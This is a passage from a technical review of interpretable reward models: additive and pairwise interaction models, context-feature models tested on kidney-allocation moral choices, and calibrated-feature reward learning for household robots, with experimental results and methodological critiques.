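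score = Σ wⱼ(q) fⱼ(xⱼ).

Here q stands for the features of the query and xⱼ for a feature of the document. Each weight is a sum of functions of single query features, so distance could count for more when someone is looking for a hotel. The interaction is restricted because the weights are always positive. A query feature can strengthen or weaken a preference but cannot reverse it, so the model could not represent experts liking technical language and beginners disliking it.

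Zhuang and colleagues measured performance with NDCG, a score out of 100 that is higher when the most relevant results are nearer the top. On data from the Chrome Web Store, the weights raised NDCG for the top five results from 34.9 to 39.9. The version without weights did not use the user's region, language or route to the page, so the gain reflects both that information and the interactions.

On Web30K, a public data set without separate query features, the additive model scored 43.3 and an unrestricted neural network scored 45.4. Feeding the outputs of the additive model's one-feature functions into an unrestricted network raised the score to 46.3, so the additive model was also useful as a first stage. The training objective mattered more than either change, since an additive network with the same structure scored only 33.6 when it learned to predict relevance ratings instead of the order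 of documents.

Zhuang and colleagues left pairwise terms between document features to future work. Lucchese and colleagues later added up to 50 pairs to an additive model built from decision trees, with these results for the top ten documents:

| Data set | NDCG, additive | NDCG, with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Web30K | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| Yahoo | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| Istella-S | 72.4 | 74.0 |

On Web30K, an unrestricted version scored close to 52, so adding 46 pairs closed about half of the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first few pairs. Interactions did better here than in the Moral Machine study, but the test queries came from the same sources as the training queries, so the results don't show how well the pairs generalise to new combinations.

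### Performance on unfamiliar regions

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested pairwise models on combinations of feature values missing from training. Their model includes every pair but restricts each pair function to sums of products of smooth or piecewise-linear curves. For each data set, they used a search algorithm to look for a connected region of feature values that was hard to predict from the rest of the data, then removed this region from training and used it as the test set. They compared their model with LightGBM, which uses decision trees and can learn interactions of any order.

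The pairwise model and LightGBM both usually did worse on the missing regions than on ordinary test data. R², the share of variance in the outcome that a model explains, fell less for the pairwise model on 18 of 22 data sets. The difference averaged 0.25, but two data sets account for much of this, and the median was 0.12.

This is encouraging evidence for limiting interactions to pairs, but the models also differ in other ways. For example, LightGBM predicts in steps, while the pairwise model can continue a slope across a gap in the data. The experiment also didn't include a purely additive model, so it can't show whether the pairs helped or harmed performance in the missing regions.

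### Use in reward learning

Researchers have rarely used selected pairwise terms in reward models. In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) inferred an additive reward from records of how clinicians treated patients, but each of its terms used only one feature. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, a policy trained on this reward scored −0.89, compared with −0.95 for a neural-network reward, −6.45 for a linear one and −0.88 for the simulated expert. The true reward was additive, so the simulation could not show any harm from leaving out interactions. The additive model that Sprejer and colleagues used to combine ten judges' scores also had no pairwise terms.

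Research on human decisions has closer examples. *RUMBoost* (2024) presents a model of travel choices that works like a reward model with several options, and adds an interaction between age and travel time. In the fitted model, older people dislike even short cycling trips, while younger people mainly dislike long ones. However, the researchers chose this pair by hand, as an illustration. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) adds pair terms to an additive value function, but learns from options people have sorted into classes rather than from pairwise comparisons.

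The Moral Machine regression described earlier learned from pairwise choices and selected its interactions, but it barely improved on the additive model. A similar test on chatbot answers could use the 14 scores in the compositional preference models, which form 91 pairs. With one weight per pair and 20,000 comparisons, estimating all 91 weights would add only about 0.002 to the expected Bradley–Terry loss.

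## Letting a few context features change how the others count

Choosing interactions pair by pair allows any two features to interact. In some decisions, though, one or two features, called context features, may change how all the others count. For example, whether a patient has dependents might change how much the patient's other features matter. Cousins and colleagues, whose axioms for additive choice appeared earlier, built a reward model around a small set of context features and tested it on choices between kidney patients.

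### The two-stage model

The model describes a choice in two stages. First, an editing function transforms each feature of an option. It might ignore the feature, apply a threshold to it, or flatten it at high values. The option's context features select which editing function applies. A fixed rule then compares the edited options. With Bradley–Terry as the fixed rule, the reward is

r(x) = g(c) + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ; c),

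where c stands for the values of the context features, g(c) is their own contribution, and the sum runs over the other features. Without any context features, this is the ordinary additive model.

Here is an invented example in which the context feature is whether a patient has dependents:

| Contribution to the reward | No dependents | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| The context itself | 0 | 2 |
| One decade of life gained | 0 | 0 |
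| Three decades of life gained | 1.2 | 0 |
| Heavy drinking before diagnosis | −1 | −1 |

Patient A has no dependents, would gain three decades and did not drink, which gives a reward of 1.2. Patient B has dependents (2), would gain one decade (0) and drank heavily (−1), which gives a reward of 1. The model predicts that people choose A with probability 0.55. If A had dependents too, the decades gained would stop counting, A's reward would be 2, and the probability would rise to 0.73. The model edits each patient's features according to that patient's own dependents, so nothing about B can change how A's features count.

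The four-cell table fits this form whether correctness or detail is the context feature, because an interaction between two features is symmetrical. People's choices can show which feature is the context only if that feature interacts with at least two others.

With one context feature, the two-stage model is a pairwise model restricted to pairs that include that feature. If there are five features in total, it allows four of the ten possible pairs. With two context features, it also allows three-way interactions between those two and any other feature, which a pairwise model cannot represent. It never allows two features outside the context to interact.

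### The axiom and the tree

The axiom behind this model is conditionally interactive compositionality. It weakens the noninteractive axiom by applying it only to features outside the context. If two such features of an option x change, the probabilities of choosing x over each version with one change must determine the probability of choosing x over the version with both.

Cousins and colleagues state a theorem that this axiom, complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span together imply the two-stage formula with some S-shaped curve σ. As with the additive theorem, the axiom must be read more strongly, so that within a given context, changing a feature shifts the reward by the same amount whatever the other non-context features are.

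The same model can take the form of a decision tree that splits only on the context features and has an additive model in each leaf. Each leaf's additive model scores the remaining features of the options that reach it, so a reader can inspect the whole model as one set of curves per leaf.

Comparisons between two options in the same leaf reveal the leaf's curves but not g(c), which cancels. Putting the leaves on a common scale requires comparisons between options in different leaves. If the context is a property of the prompt, both options share it, so g(c) always cancels.

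### How quickly the data thin out

Each added context feature multiplies the number of leaves. In the first of the two kidney studies, patients had four features with three possible values each, and the training data contained about 268 comparisons per person. The table shows how the data would spread across leaves, and the increase in Bradley–Terry loss expected from estimating the weights without penalties or constraints:

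| Context features | Leaves | Comparisons inside each leaf | Weights to estimate | Expected increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 268 | 8 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 20 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.3 | 44 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.149 |

Each added context feature cuts the number of comparisons inside a leaf by a factor of nine, because both patients have to land in the same leaf. Comparisons between patients in different leaves also carry information about the curves, so there is somewhat more useful data than this column shows. With three context features, the model can give each of the 81 possible patients any reward, so it no longer restricts interactions.

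When there are many features, a model with a few context features needs relatively few weights. For 20 yes-or-no features, an additive model has 20 weights, a model with one context feature has 39, and a model with three has 143. A model with every pairwise interaction has 210.

Cousins and colleagues also penalise differences between a feature's editing functions in different contexts, so data from other leaves help to fit a leaf that has little of its own. The penalty also determines how the model treats combinations missing from the training data. Suppose correctness is the context feature and the training data contain no detailed, wrong answers. The data then don't show how detail affects the reward for wrong answers, so the penalty makes the effect the same as for correct answers, and the model wrongly rewards the detail, just as an additive model does.

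Rewards for new combinations of features outside the context are easier to predict. If the reward has the assumed form, the additive model in each leaf can predict them from other cases in that leaf.

### The kidney experiments

The data came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024), which tested whether people answer the same moral question the same way on different days. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

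In Study One, the patients differed in child dependents, decades of life gained from the transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, and past serious crimes. In Study Two, they differed in elderly dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, expected weekly working hours after the transplant, and obesity. Most questions used random feature values.

Cousins and colleagues dropped the repeated questions and the sessions in which people failed an attention check. This left 15 people in Study One, with about 383 answers each, and 40 in Study Two, with about 330 each. They trained a separate model for each person on a random 70% of that person's answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times.

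They also required every editing function to be monotone, so it could only rise or only fall as the feature increased. Each person's model had one context feature, which the researchers chose by trying every feature and keeping the one with the lowest error on a fifth of the training data. One version of the model minimised the Bradley–Terry loss, also called cross-entropy. The other used the hinge loss, which is designed for predicting the choice rather than its probability.

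The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, cross-entropy | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Two-stage, hinge | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.08) |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| Ordinary GAM | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.08) |
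| Random forest | 0.86 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.04) | 0.87 (0.08) |
| Decision tree | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.11) |

The two-stage model was as accurate as logistic regression in Study One and beat it by one point in Study Two, while accuracy varied by five or six points from person to person. Comparing the two models person by person could detect a smaller gain, but Cousins and colleagues do not report such a test. They describe the models' accuracy as comparable for every participant.

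There was little room for improvement anyway. On the questions that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, people gave their own most common answer 96.1% of the time in Study One and 93.1% in Study Two. On these questions, a model that always gives the same answer to the same question cannot exceed those figures. The limit for random questions may differ, because the researchers made half of the repeated questions easy and half difficult.

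The two-stage model beat the ordinary GAM by three points in Study One and six in Study Two, but these gains may not come from the context feature. Plain logistic regression beat the GAM by almost as much, even though a GAM can represent any reward that logistic regression can, so the GAM probably overfitted. The two-stage model has both a context feature and monotone curves, and monotone curves reduce overfitting with or without a context feature. Separating the two effects would require fitting a monotone additive model without a context feature to the same people's data.

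Cousins and colleagues did fit such a model, but only to simulated people. The five simulated people followed simple rules, such as giving a patient one point for having dependents and another for having waited more than six years, and each made 1,000 choices. The two-stage model beat logistic regression by four points on these data, but the researchers gave it no context features, so the gain came from its curves. The GAM also beat logistic regression here, which fits the overfitting explanation, since it had 700 training comparisons per simulated person and fewer than 300 per real one.

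The two-stage model beat its competitors on every simulated person except one, who chose whichever patient was better on more features. This rule can lead the person to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and no reward function can reproduce such a cycle.

Boerstler and colleagues also found that when they predicted choices from the differences between the two patients' features, adding each patient's raw feature values did not improve the fit. This is not evidence for or against interactions, because in a linear regression raw values could help only if people treated the patient labelled A differently from the one labelled B. Random assignment to the two positions rules that out whether or not the reward function has interactions.

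### Participant P4

The paper's main example of a learned interaction comes from P4, a participant in Study One. Dependents and drinking influenced P4's choices most, and past crimes hardly mattered. Having one dependent instead of none counted for much more than having two instead of one. Gaining more decades of life counted in a patient's favour only if the patient had no dependents.

The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's held-out choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. If P4 gave a typical number of answers, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the advantage over logistic regression could be due to chance. The decision tree also found the interaction between dependents and life gained, but it learned from the same answers, so its finding is not independent confirmation.

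The method gave every real participant a context feature, whether they needed one or not, because the candidates did not include an empty context. It also chose among the candidates using only about 54 answers per person. At P4's level of accuracy, an accuracy estimate from 54 answers has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Refitting the model to random resamples of P4's answers would show how often the same interaction reappears.

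A more direct test would ask P4 to choose between patients who have the same nonzero number of dependents and differ only in the years they would gain. If the two-stage model is right, P4 should be indifferent, whereas logistic regression predicts a preference for the patient who would gain more years. Only about six of 383 random questions would have this form, so an experimenter would have to include them deliberately.

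### What the random splits leave untested

The random splits in these experiments do not test generalisation to new combinations. In Study One, the 268 training comparisons contain 536 patient descriptions, but only 81 patients are possible, so a given patient has about a 0.1% chance of being absent from training. Study Two has many more possible patients, so some test patients are new, but each pair of feature values appears in training many times. If people's preferences contain only pairwise interactions, almost every combination that matters in the test has already appeared in training.

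The existing data would support a better test, such as holding out every Study One comparison involving a patient with two dependents and three decades to gain, about 80 of a typical person's 383 answers. If P4 ignores extra decades for any patient with dependents, a two-stage model could learn this from patients with one dependent and apply it to those with two, but only if the penalty or a grouping of contexts extended the rule to both groups.

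Shuffling answers from ten sessions also hides changes over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people's answers to similar kidney questions over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. In three of four analyses, error grew significantly with the number of questions since training for the people whose answers and fitted models were least stable. An accuracy of 90% on shuffled answers may therefore overstate how well a model would predict someone's choices a week later.

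### The case for modelling how people decide

Cousins and colleagues care more about whether a model is "cognitively faithful" than whether it is accurate. A cognitively faithful model reaches its predictions in the way the person reaches decisions. Kidney allocation has no agreed right answer to check a model against, so they argue that users need to examine the model's reasoning. They add that people expect an AI system to justify a moral decision as a human would. A wrong account of someone's reasoning could also lead to wrong predictions in unfamiliar cases, even if it works well on familiar ones.

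Much of the motivation for the two-stage model comes from interviews. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the US public which features should matter, then had them explain which patient they chose in each of three pairs. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise reshaped features. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two. Two said that dependents matter only when the dependents or the patient are young. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't think like me", which is the same concern that motivates the two-stage model.

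The two-stage model can express some of the rules that people described, but not all of them:

| Rule | Additive model | Two-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of dependents counts the same | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting time counts only from about five years | Yes | Yes |
| Dependents count only if the patient is young | No | Yes, with age as context |
| Compare years of life first, and dependents only if the years are close | No | No |
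| Give a patient one point for each feature on which they are better | No | No |

The last two rules depend on both patients at once. Suppose someone chooses the patient who would gain more years, unless the gap is five years or less, in which case they choose the one with more dependents. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 14 and has one, and C would gain 18 and has none. This person prefers A to B and B to C because of their dependents, but prefers C to A because the gap is eight years. The general two-stage framework allows other comparison rules, but any version that scores the patients separately cannot reproduce this cycle.

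Some interview evidence for interactions could also be explained by a simpler, additive model. One person reported placing more weight on waiting time in a comparison where the patients were otherwise similar, which Keswani and colleagues treat as context-dependent importance. But waiting time also decides more choices in an additive model when the other differences are small, even though its weight never changes. When the interviewers described five possible strategies, many people said that the closest to their own was assigning weights to features and adding them up, although they could give only rough relative weights.

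*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such accounts can be trusted. People made 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes, then reported how they had decided. Their reported weights agreed well with weights fitted to their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The standardised relationship between reporting a shortcut and apparently using it was only 0.22 to 0.27. Interviews may therefore be a better guide to which features matter to someone than to whether those features interact.

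Some evidence suggests that people want faithful models. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the US to choose between equally accurate AI systems for 16 tasks. A significant majority preferred a system with human-like reasoning for five of the tasks, including medical allocation and bail decisions. The descriptions may have favoured that system, since they compared the reasoning of "a thoughtful, informed person" with a process that could feel "unfamiliar or foreign". The survey also described human-like reasoning in general, whereas the two-stage model is meant to reproduce one particular person's reasoning.

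Even so, a preference for faithful models doesn't show that the two-stage model is faithful. Logistic regression predicted the kidney choices about as well but explained them differently, so accuracy cannot decide which explanation is right. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether people understand or trust the fitted models. One possible check is to compare each person's model with their own description of how they decided. The 404-person study did this with simple logistic models. According to the models, the people with the most stable answers relied on few features, but those people reported that more features mattered. Either the models missed something or the people misdescribed their own choices.

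## Learning how the situation changes each feature separately

The kidney studies inferred the role of context from people's overall choices, but a researcher can also ask about it directly, one feature at a time. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu took this approach with household robots in *Context Matters* (2025), published in 2026 as *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*. In their main example, a robot moving around a kitchen, distance from the stove interacts with the stove's heat. The robot can pass over the stove when it is off, but should keep away when it is hot, and stay further away the hotter it gets.

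### Reshaping each feature

Each feature gets its own small neural network. The network takes the feature's ordinary value φᵢ(s) and a full description s of the situation, and returns a new value φ′ᵢ between 0 and 1, which is the calibrated feature. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features:

r(s) = θ₁φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + … + θ_M φ′_M(φ_M(s), s).

In the two-stage model, the researcher or a search procedure picks the context features. Here the description s includes everything, and training has to determine which parts matter for each feature. In the experiments, s consisted of 23 numbers for the robot's position, the objects around it and properties such as the stove's heat.

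To simulate people's answers, the researchers wrote a formula for how heat changes the value of distance from the stove. It gives these values, with heat and distance both scaled from 0 to 1:

| Heat | Distance 0 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.75 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barely warm (0.1) | 0 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Half (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Full (1) | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |

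Increasing the distance from 0.75 to 1 adds nothing when the stove is off, 0.44 at half heat and 0.94 at full heat. Weighting distance more heavily as heat rises could not produce this table, because heat also changes how far away is far enough. The network therefore outputs a reshaped feature and not just a weight.

The reward formula places almost no limit on interactions, because each network receives the whole situation and a single one could in principle represent any reward. The training data does restrict them, because each network learns only from questions about its own feature.

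### Contextual feature queries

In a contextual feature query, a person sees two states of the robot and its surroundings and says in which one the robot better respects a named feature, given the context. When asked about distance from the laptop, someone might prefer a state with an empty mug to one with a full mug right next to the laptop. They can also answer that the two states are equivalent. This is the natural answer about distance from the stove when the stove is off in both states, wherever the robot is.

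The network's outputs for the two states, v₁ and v₂, predict the answer through the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for one answer is

ℓ = −y log σ(v₁ − v₂) − (1 − y) log σ(v₂ − v₁),

where y is 1 if the person picked the first state, 0 if they picked the second and 0.5 if they called the states equivalent. The last case counts as half a win for each state, so the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two outputs are equal. It rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1. The total loss for K answers is

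L = (1/K) × (λ × sum of ℓ over equivalent pairs + sum of ℓ over other pairs).

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues set λ to 10, so an "equivalent" answer counts ten times as much as a choice. They also added a small penalty on large outputs.

Without the "equivalent" option, a person who saw no difference would have to pick at random. Each random pick would push the two outputs apart, and it would take many picks for these pushes to cancel out. A single "equivalent" answer pulls the outputs together. These answers let the network learn that stove distance stops mattering in some contexts, or that the fullness of the cup has nothing to do with the stove.

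Very consistent answers cause a different problem. If a person never makes a mistake, their answers reveal the order of the states but not the size of the gaps between them. Cubing every value in the table above would leave all the error-free answers unchanged but would change the weighted sum of this feature and the others. Smith and Dyer described the same difficulty for curves drawn from rankings. The researchers acknowledge that comparisons give only an ordering, and report that this sometimes made the networks' errors slow to approach zero.

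### Reusing the context effects

An ordinary reward model learns how the situation changes each feature together with how much the person cares about each feature compared with the others. Learning these separately should help generalisation, because if only the person's priorities change, the robot can keep its calibrated features and learn new weights θ. With three features, this means learning three numbers, which a few comparisons can estimate roughly.

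This saving depends on the strong assumption that only the weights change between people and tasks, while the shape of each interaction stays the same. In the table, the double difference for near and far, off and fully hot, is 1, so it contributes θ to the reward. For a person who cares twice as much about the stove, the interaction is twice as large but has the same shape. Now suppose one task involves carrying a plastic spatula, which melts only at high heat, and another a towel, which could catch fire on any lit burner. The curves then differ, and new weights alone would not fix the reward. The network could still learn both curves if the description of the situation included the object and the queries covered it.

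The design also gives some reason to expect correct predictions for new combinations. If, after training, the cup doesn't affect the stove network's output and the stove doesn't affect the cup network's, the model can score a full cup near a hot stove even if the two never appeared together in the training data. The score would be wrong if the combination were worse than the sum of its parts, for example because hot coffee spilt on a burner starts a fire.

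### The simulated robot tasks

In the simulations, a robot arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. Each task had three features, such as distance from the stove, distance from the laptop and the angle of the cup.

In the first experiment, context affected one of the three features, and that feature's network learned from 100 contextual feature queries. In the second, context affected all three features, and each network learned from 100 queries. The researchers then kept the networks fixed and learned ten held-out rewards from ordinary comparisons between states. The baselines were multi-task models, which learn a shared summary of the state from overall preferences. They used the same total number of pre-training queries, either all for one training reward or divided among 10, 25 or 50.

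The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each method predicted correctly after 5 or 10 comparisons from the new reward. The rows for one affected feature are averages over the three choices of feature. The baseline is the best multi-task model in each case.

| Task | Features affected | Calibrated, 5 | Baseline, 5 | Calibrated, 10 | Baseline, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | One | 80.0 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 70.0 |
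| Block | All three | 80.8 | 74.2 | 84.8 | 77.3 |
| Cup | One | 77.5 | 66.8 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| Cup | All three | 80.7 | 71.4 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Utensil | One | 82.8 | 72.2 | 84.8 | 77.2 |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3 | 75.4 | 82.3 | 77.5 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 15% comes from the block task with only stove distance affected, where calibrated features reached 80.2% after five comparisons, compared with 65.3% for the best baseline. The gain was 5 to 15 percentage points with one affected feature and 4 to 10 with all three affected.

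The gap narrowed because the baselines improved, while calibrated features did about equally well in both experiments. The baselines had three times as many pre-training queries in the second experiment. In the first, the version with 50 training rewards had only two queries per reward. So the narrower gap may be due to the extra queries as much as to the number of affected features.

The paper also claims that calibrated features need a tenth as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy. This figure counts only the queries used to learn a new reward, not those used in pre-training. If a baseline needs 50 queries per reward, calibrated features need 5, and each method uses 100 more in pre-training, the totals are 150 and 105 for one new reward, and 1,100 and 200 for 20. The saving therefore matters most for a robot that has to adapt to many trade-offs.

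### How far the simulations test the idea

Every simulated reward was a weighted sum of calibrated features, as the model assumes. The held-out rewards differed from the training rewards only in their weights, which ranged from −1 to 1, so some simulated people wanted the robot as close to a hot stove as possible. The simulated people were also very reliable, picking the better state 88% of the time when the two differed by just 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. The results show that the method recovers rewards of the assumed form from few comparisons, but not how often real preferences have that form.

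The comparison with the baselines does not isolate the effect of calibration, because the calibrated model had other advantages. It was given the three relevant features by name and, in the first experiment, was also told which one depended on context. It then had only three weights to learn for each new reward, while the baselines had to fit a small neural network. Testing a weighted sum of the uncalibrated features would show how much the context effects contributed, but there is no result for this. Another useful comparison would be an additive model with interaction terms for the six pairs of a feature and a context variable.

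The test states came from the same random draw as the training states, so the experiments do not test generalisation to new combinations. A suitable test for the cup task would remove every state with both a hot stove and a full cup from training, then measure accuracy on those states. If the networks had learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, accuracy should barely fall.

The stove, the laptop and the person never moved either. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) shows why this can matter. The researchers placed a cup next to a laptop and moved a robot's arm away to teach the robot to avoid the laptop. All the models they tried learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood. When the researchers moved the laptop instead of the arm, one model learned to avoid the laptop itself. The calibrated networks receive the distance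 from the stove as an input, which should make this mistake less likely, but only a test with the stove moved would show whether they avoid it.

### Learning that a feature does not matter

The simulated networks failed on the example that motivated them. When the stove was off, the calibrated value should have been constant, but it still changed with the robot's distance from the stove. The same happened with the laptop when the cup was empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute these failures to random sampling, which can miss important situations.

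The details of the simulation support this explanation. Heat was a random number between 0 and 1, so the stove was almost never exactly off. In the table of stove values, the robot directly over the stove scores 1 when the stove is off and 0 when it is barely warm, and a model cannot learn that jump from data on warm stoves alone. The test states were drawn the same way, so the accuracy figures do not reflect this failure. The researchers later ran a study with real people using eight evenly spaced heat settings, so the stove was off in about one state in eight, and they did not see the failure.

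The remedy is to collect answers in the contexts where a feature should stop mattering. Ngui and colleagues did this for a robot that had to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. They recorded the arm moving away from the laptop with an open cup, then added an equal number of "no preference" recordings with a closed cup. Training pushed the model to give every point in a "no preference" recording the same value. "Equivalent" answers serve the same purpose for calibrated features. Two of their three designs had almost no error with the closed cup. The researchers made all the recordings themselves, and ordinary users might find this harder.

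Another remedy is to tell the model what to ignore. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used a language model to read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and list the parts of the state that matter for it. During training they added random noise to each of the other parts and penalised any change in the reward:

penalty = average of Σ |r(s with part j changed) − r(s)|, summed over the irrelevant parts j.

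In robot experiments, the method beat earlier ways of learning from instructions by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. It is best suited to things that are irrelevant throughout a task. If a stove is only sometimes on, distance from it would have to count as relevant, so the penalty would not help when the stove is off.

### The study with 12 people

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach a simulated robot how its distance from a person should depend on a utensil's sharpness, and how its distance from a stove should depend on the stove's heat. Each participant answered 100 queries per feature, then inspected four unlabelled versions of that feature. One was the original, and the other three were calibrated versions trained on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers.

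| Answers used | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (4 to 28) | 12.3 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The versions calibrated with 25, 50 and 100 answers were all rated significantly higher than the original feature. The version with 50 answers was rated higher than the one with 25, but the difference between 50 and 100 was not significant. At the expected pace, answering 50 queries takes four or five minutes, which is reasonable for one feature but adds up to at least 40 minutes for ten.

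These ratings show that people can answer the queries and recognise the result as roughly what they meant, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy. Participants judged pictures of the feature's values around the workspace, and nobody went on to teach a full reward. The researchers could have checked the 50-answer versions against each person's other 50 answers, but they report only ratings and ranks. The original feature was also an easy baseline to beat, since it ignored the context that participants had just spent ten minutes teaching.

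Before answering, each participant described the preference in writing. For distance from the person, six gave the general rule that sharper utensils should be further away. Two others added that spoons and spatulas are equally sharp, and the remaining four each gave their own variant. For distance from the stove, seven gave the general rule and five gave their own variants. One of these five wanted the robot further from a hotter stove unless it was holding a spatula, which is a three-way interaction. Another described a fixed circle around the stove and did not mention heat, so an additive model might be enough for that person.

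A single reviewer sorted the descriptions, mostly by how specific they were. People who wrote the same general rule may still disagree about distances, so the true variety could be greater. The instructions told participants to teach the robot how heat or sharpness should matter, so the study cannot show how common context effects are. It does suggest that pooling many people's answers would obscure these effects where they exist.

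### Single-feature questions without context

The mushroom questions that Peng and colleagues used in their work on pragmatic feature preferences also cover single features, but they leave the context out. The training loss is a weighted average:

loss = (1 − β) × (loss on whole mushrooms) + β × (loss on single features).

Each part is a Bradley–Terry loss, and β = 0.5 worked best. The reward is a sum of one term per feature, so the answer about size trains only the size term. A contextual feature query can teach an interaction because the person judges the feature in a particular situation, whereas asking only which size is better can teach just a main effect.

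Peng and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, on written descriptions of flight preferences and in an online study with 36 participants. Combining single-feature answers with swaps of the unmentioned features produced accurate rewards from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did. The advantage was largest when only one of the six mushroom features mattered. But every true reward in these tests was additive. The participants in the online study used scoring rules that the researchers gave them, so the study shows that people can apply an additive rule feature by feature, but it doesn't test whether their own preferences are additive.

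The evidence on effort is mixed. Participants who answered the single-feature questions took significantly longer than those who only compared whole mushrooms. Those who also described the important features in words had more to do, but did not take significantly longer than the group that only compared mushrooms. With 12 people per group, chance differences between the groups could explain this.

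The kitchen gives an example of the wrong labels that swapping unmentioned features can produce. Suppose a person compares these two states and says that the angle of the cup decided it:

| | Cup | Stove | Distance from stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Upright | Fully hot | 1 |
| Rejected | Tilted | Off | 0 |

Stove distance has a calibrated value of 1 in both states, so the person has no reason to mention it. Swapping the two distances puts the robot in the preferred state directly over a hot stove, but the new training example still labels that state as better. If the person cares more about the stove than about the cup, the label is wrong. Peng and colleagues chose the more cautious of two possible procedures, which swaps only values that appear in the pair being compared, but it does not prevent this error.

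Silence about a feature is also ambiguous because, as *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out, a demonstration cannot show whether the person considered the feature unimportant or was not attending to it. Explicit reasons are safer to use than silence, and they seem to help. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang et al. (2026) trained reward models on preferences with stated reasons and report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of their baselines when the test conditions changed.

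### When people cannot judge a feature apart from the whole

Neither method helps with the earlier example of preferring a football to a basketball, because that preference can't be attributed to any single feature. The problem is milder for the gourmet whose choice of wine depends on the dish, who can't say which wine is better but can say in which meal the wine suits the dish better. Contextual feature queries can therefore handle some preferences that single-feature questions cannot.

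They run into trouble when two features that both earn reward also form each other's context. Take the four-cell table again, and suppose a person judges detail in the light of correctness:

| | Brief, wrong | Detailed, wrong | Brief, correct | Detailed, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail, judged in context | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness, judged alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
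| Correctness, judged in context | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum using this row instead | 0 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The first sum matches the true rewards. If the person also judges correctness differently depending on detail, both features contain the same interaction, and the detailed, correct answer scores 5 instead of 3. Changing the weights of the two features can't fix this. The robot tasks avoided the problem because heat, weight, fullness and sharpness were never features with their own reward weights. For chatbot answers, where correctness is both a context and a goal, a developer would have to decide which of the two features should include the interaction.

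### Features that nobody named

All of these methods need a list of features before the questions can start. In the simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), leaving out features that mattered to the user sharply increased the error in the learned preferences, while including unnecessary ones did less harm. This is a reason to keep plausible features on the list, although each one that depends on context adds another few minutes of questions.

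People can also extend the list while the robot is working. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system that lets the user correct the robot in plain language. If the user says not to spill coffee on the laptop, a language model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen it to all electronic devices and remove features that no longer seem relevant. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, the system's paths scored at least 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the best possible path. A version that could only add features scored as low as 0.59.

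The reward in this system is a plain weighted sum, so context can switch a feature on or off but cannot change it gradually. The system also depends on the language model's common sense, which the paper says fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A language model could easily suggest distance from the stove as a feature, but would be unlikely to suggest the exception someone wants for spatulas.

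## Letting the prompt or the person set the weights in language-model reward models

How much a feature is worth in a chatbot's response depends mostly on the prompt, and sometimes on the person who wrote it, just as for a household robot it depends on the state of the kitchen. Several reward models use the prompt or the person to set the weights on a list of scores, which allows either one to interact with the features.

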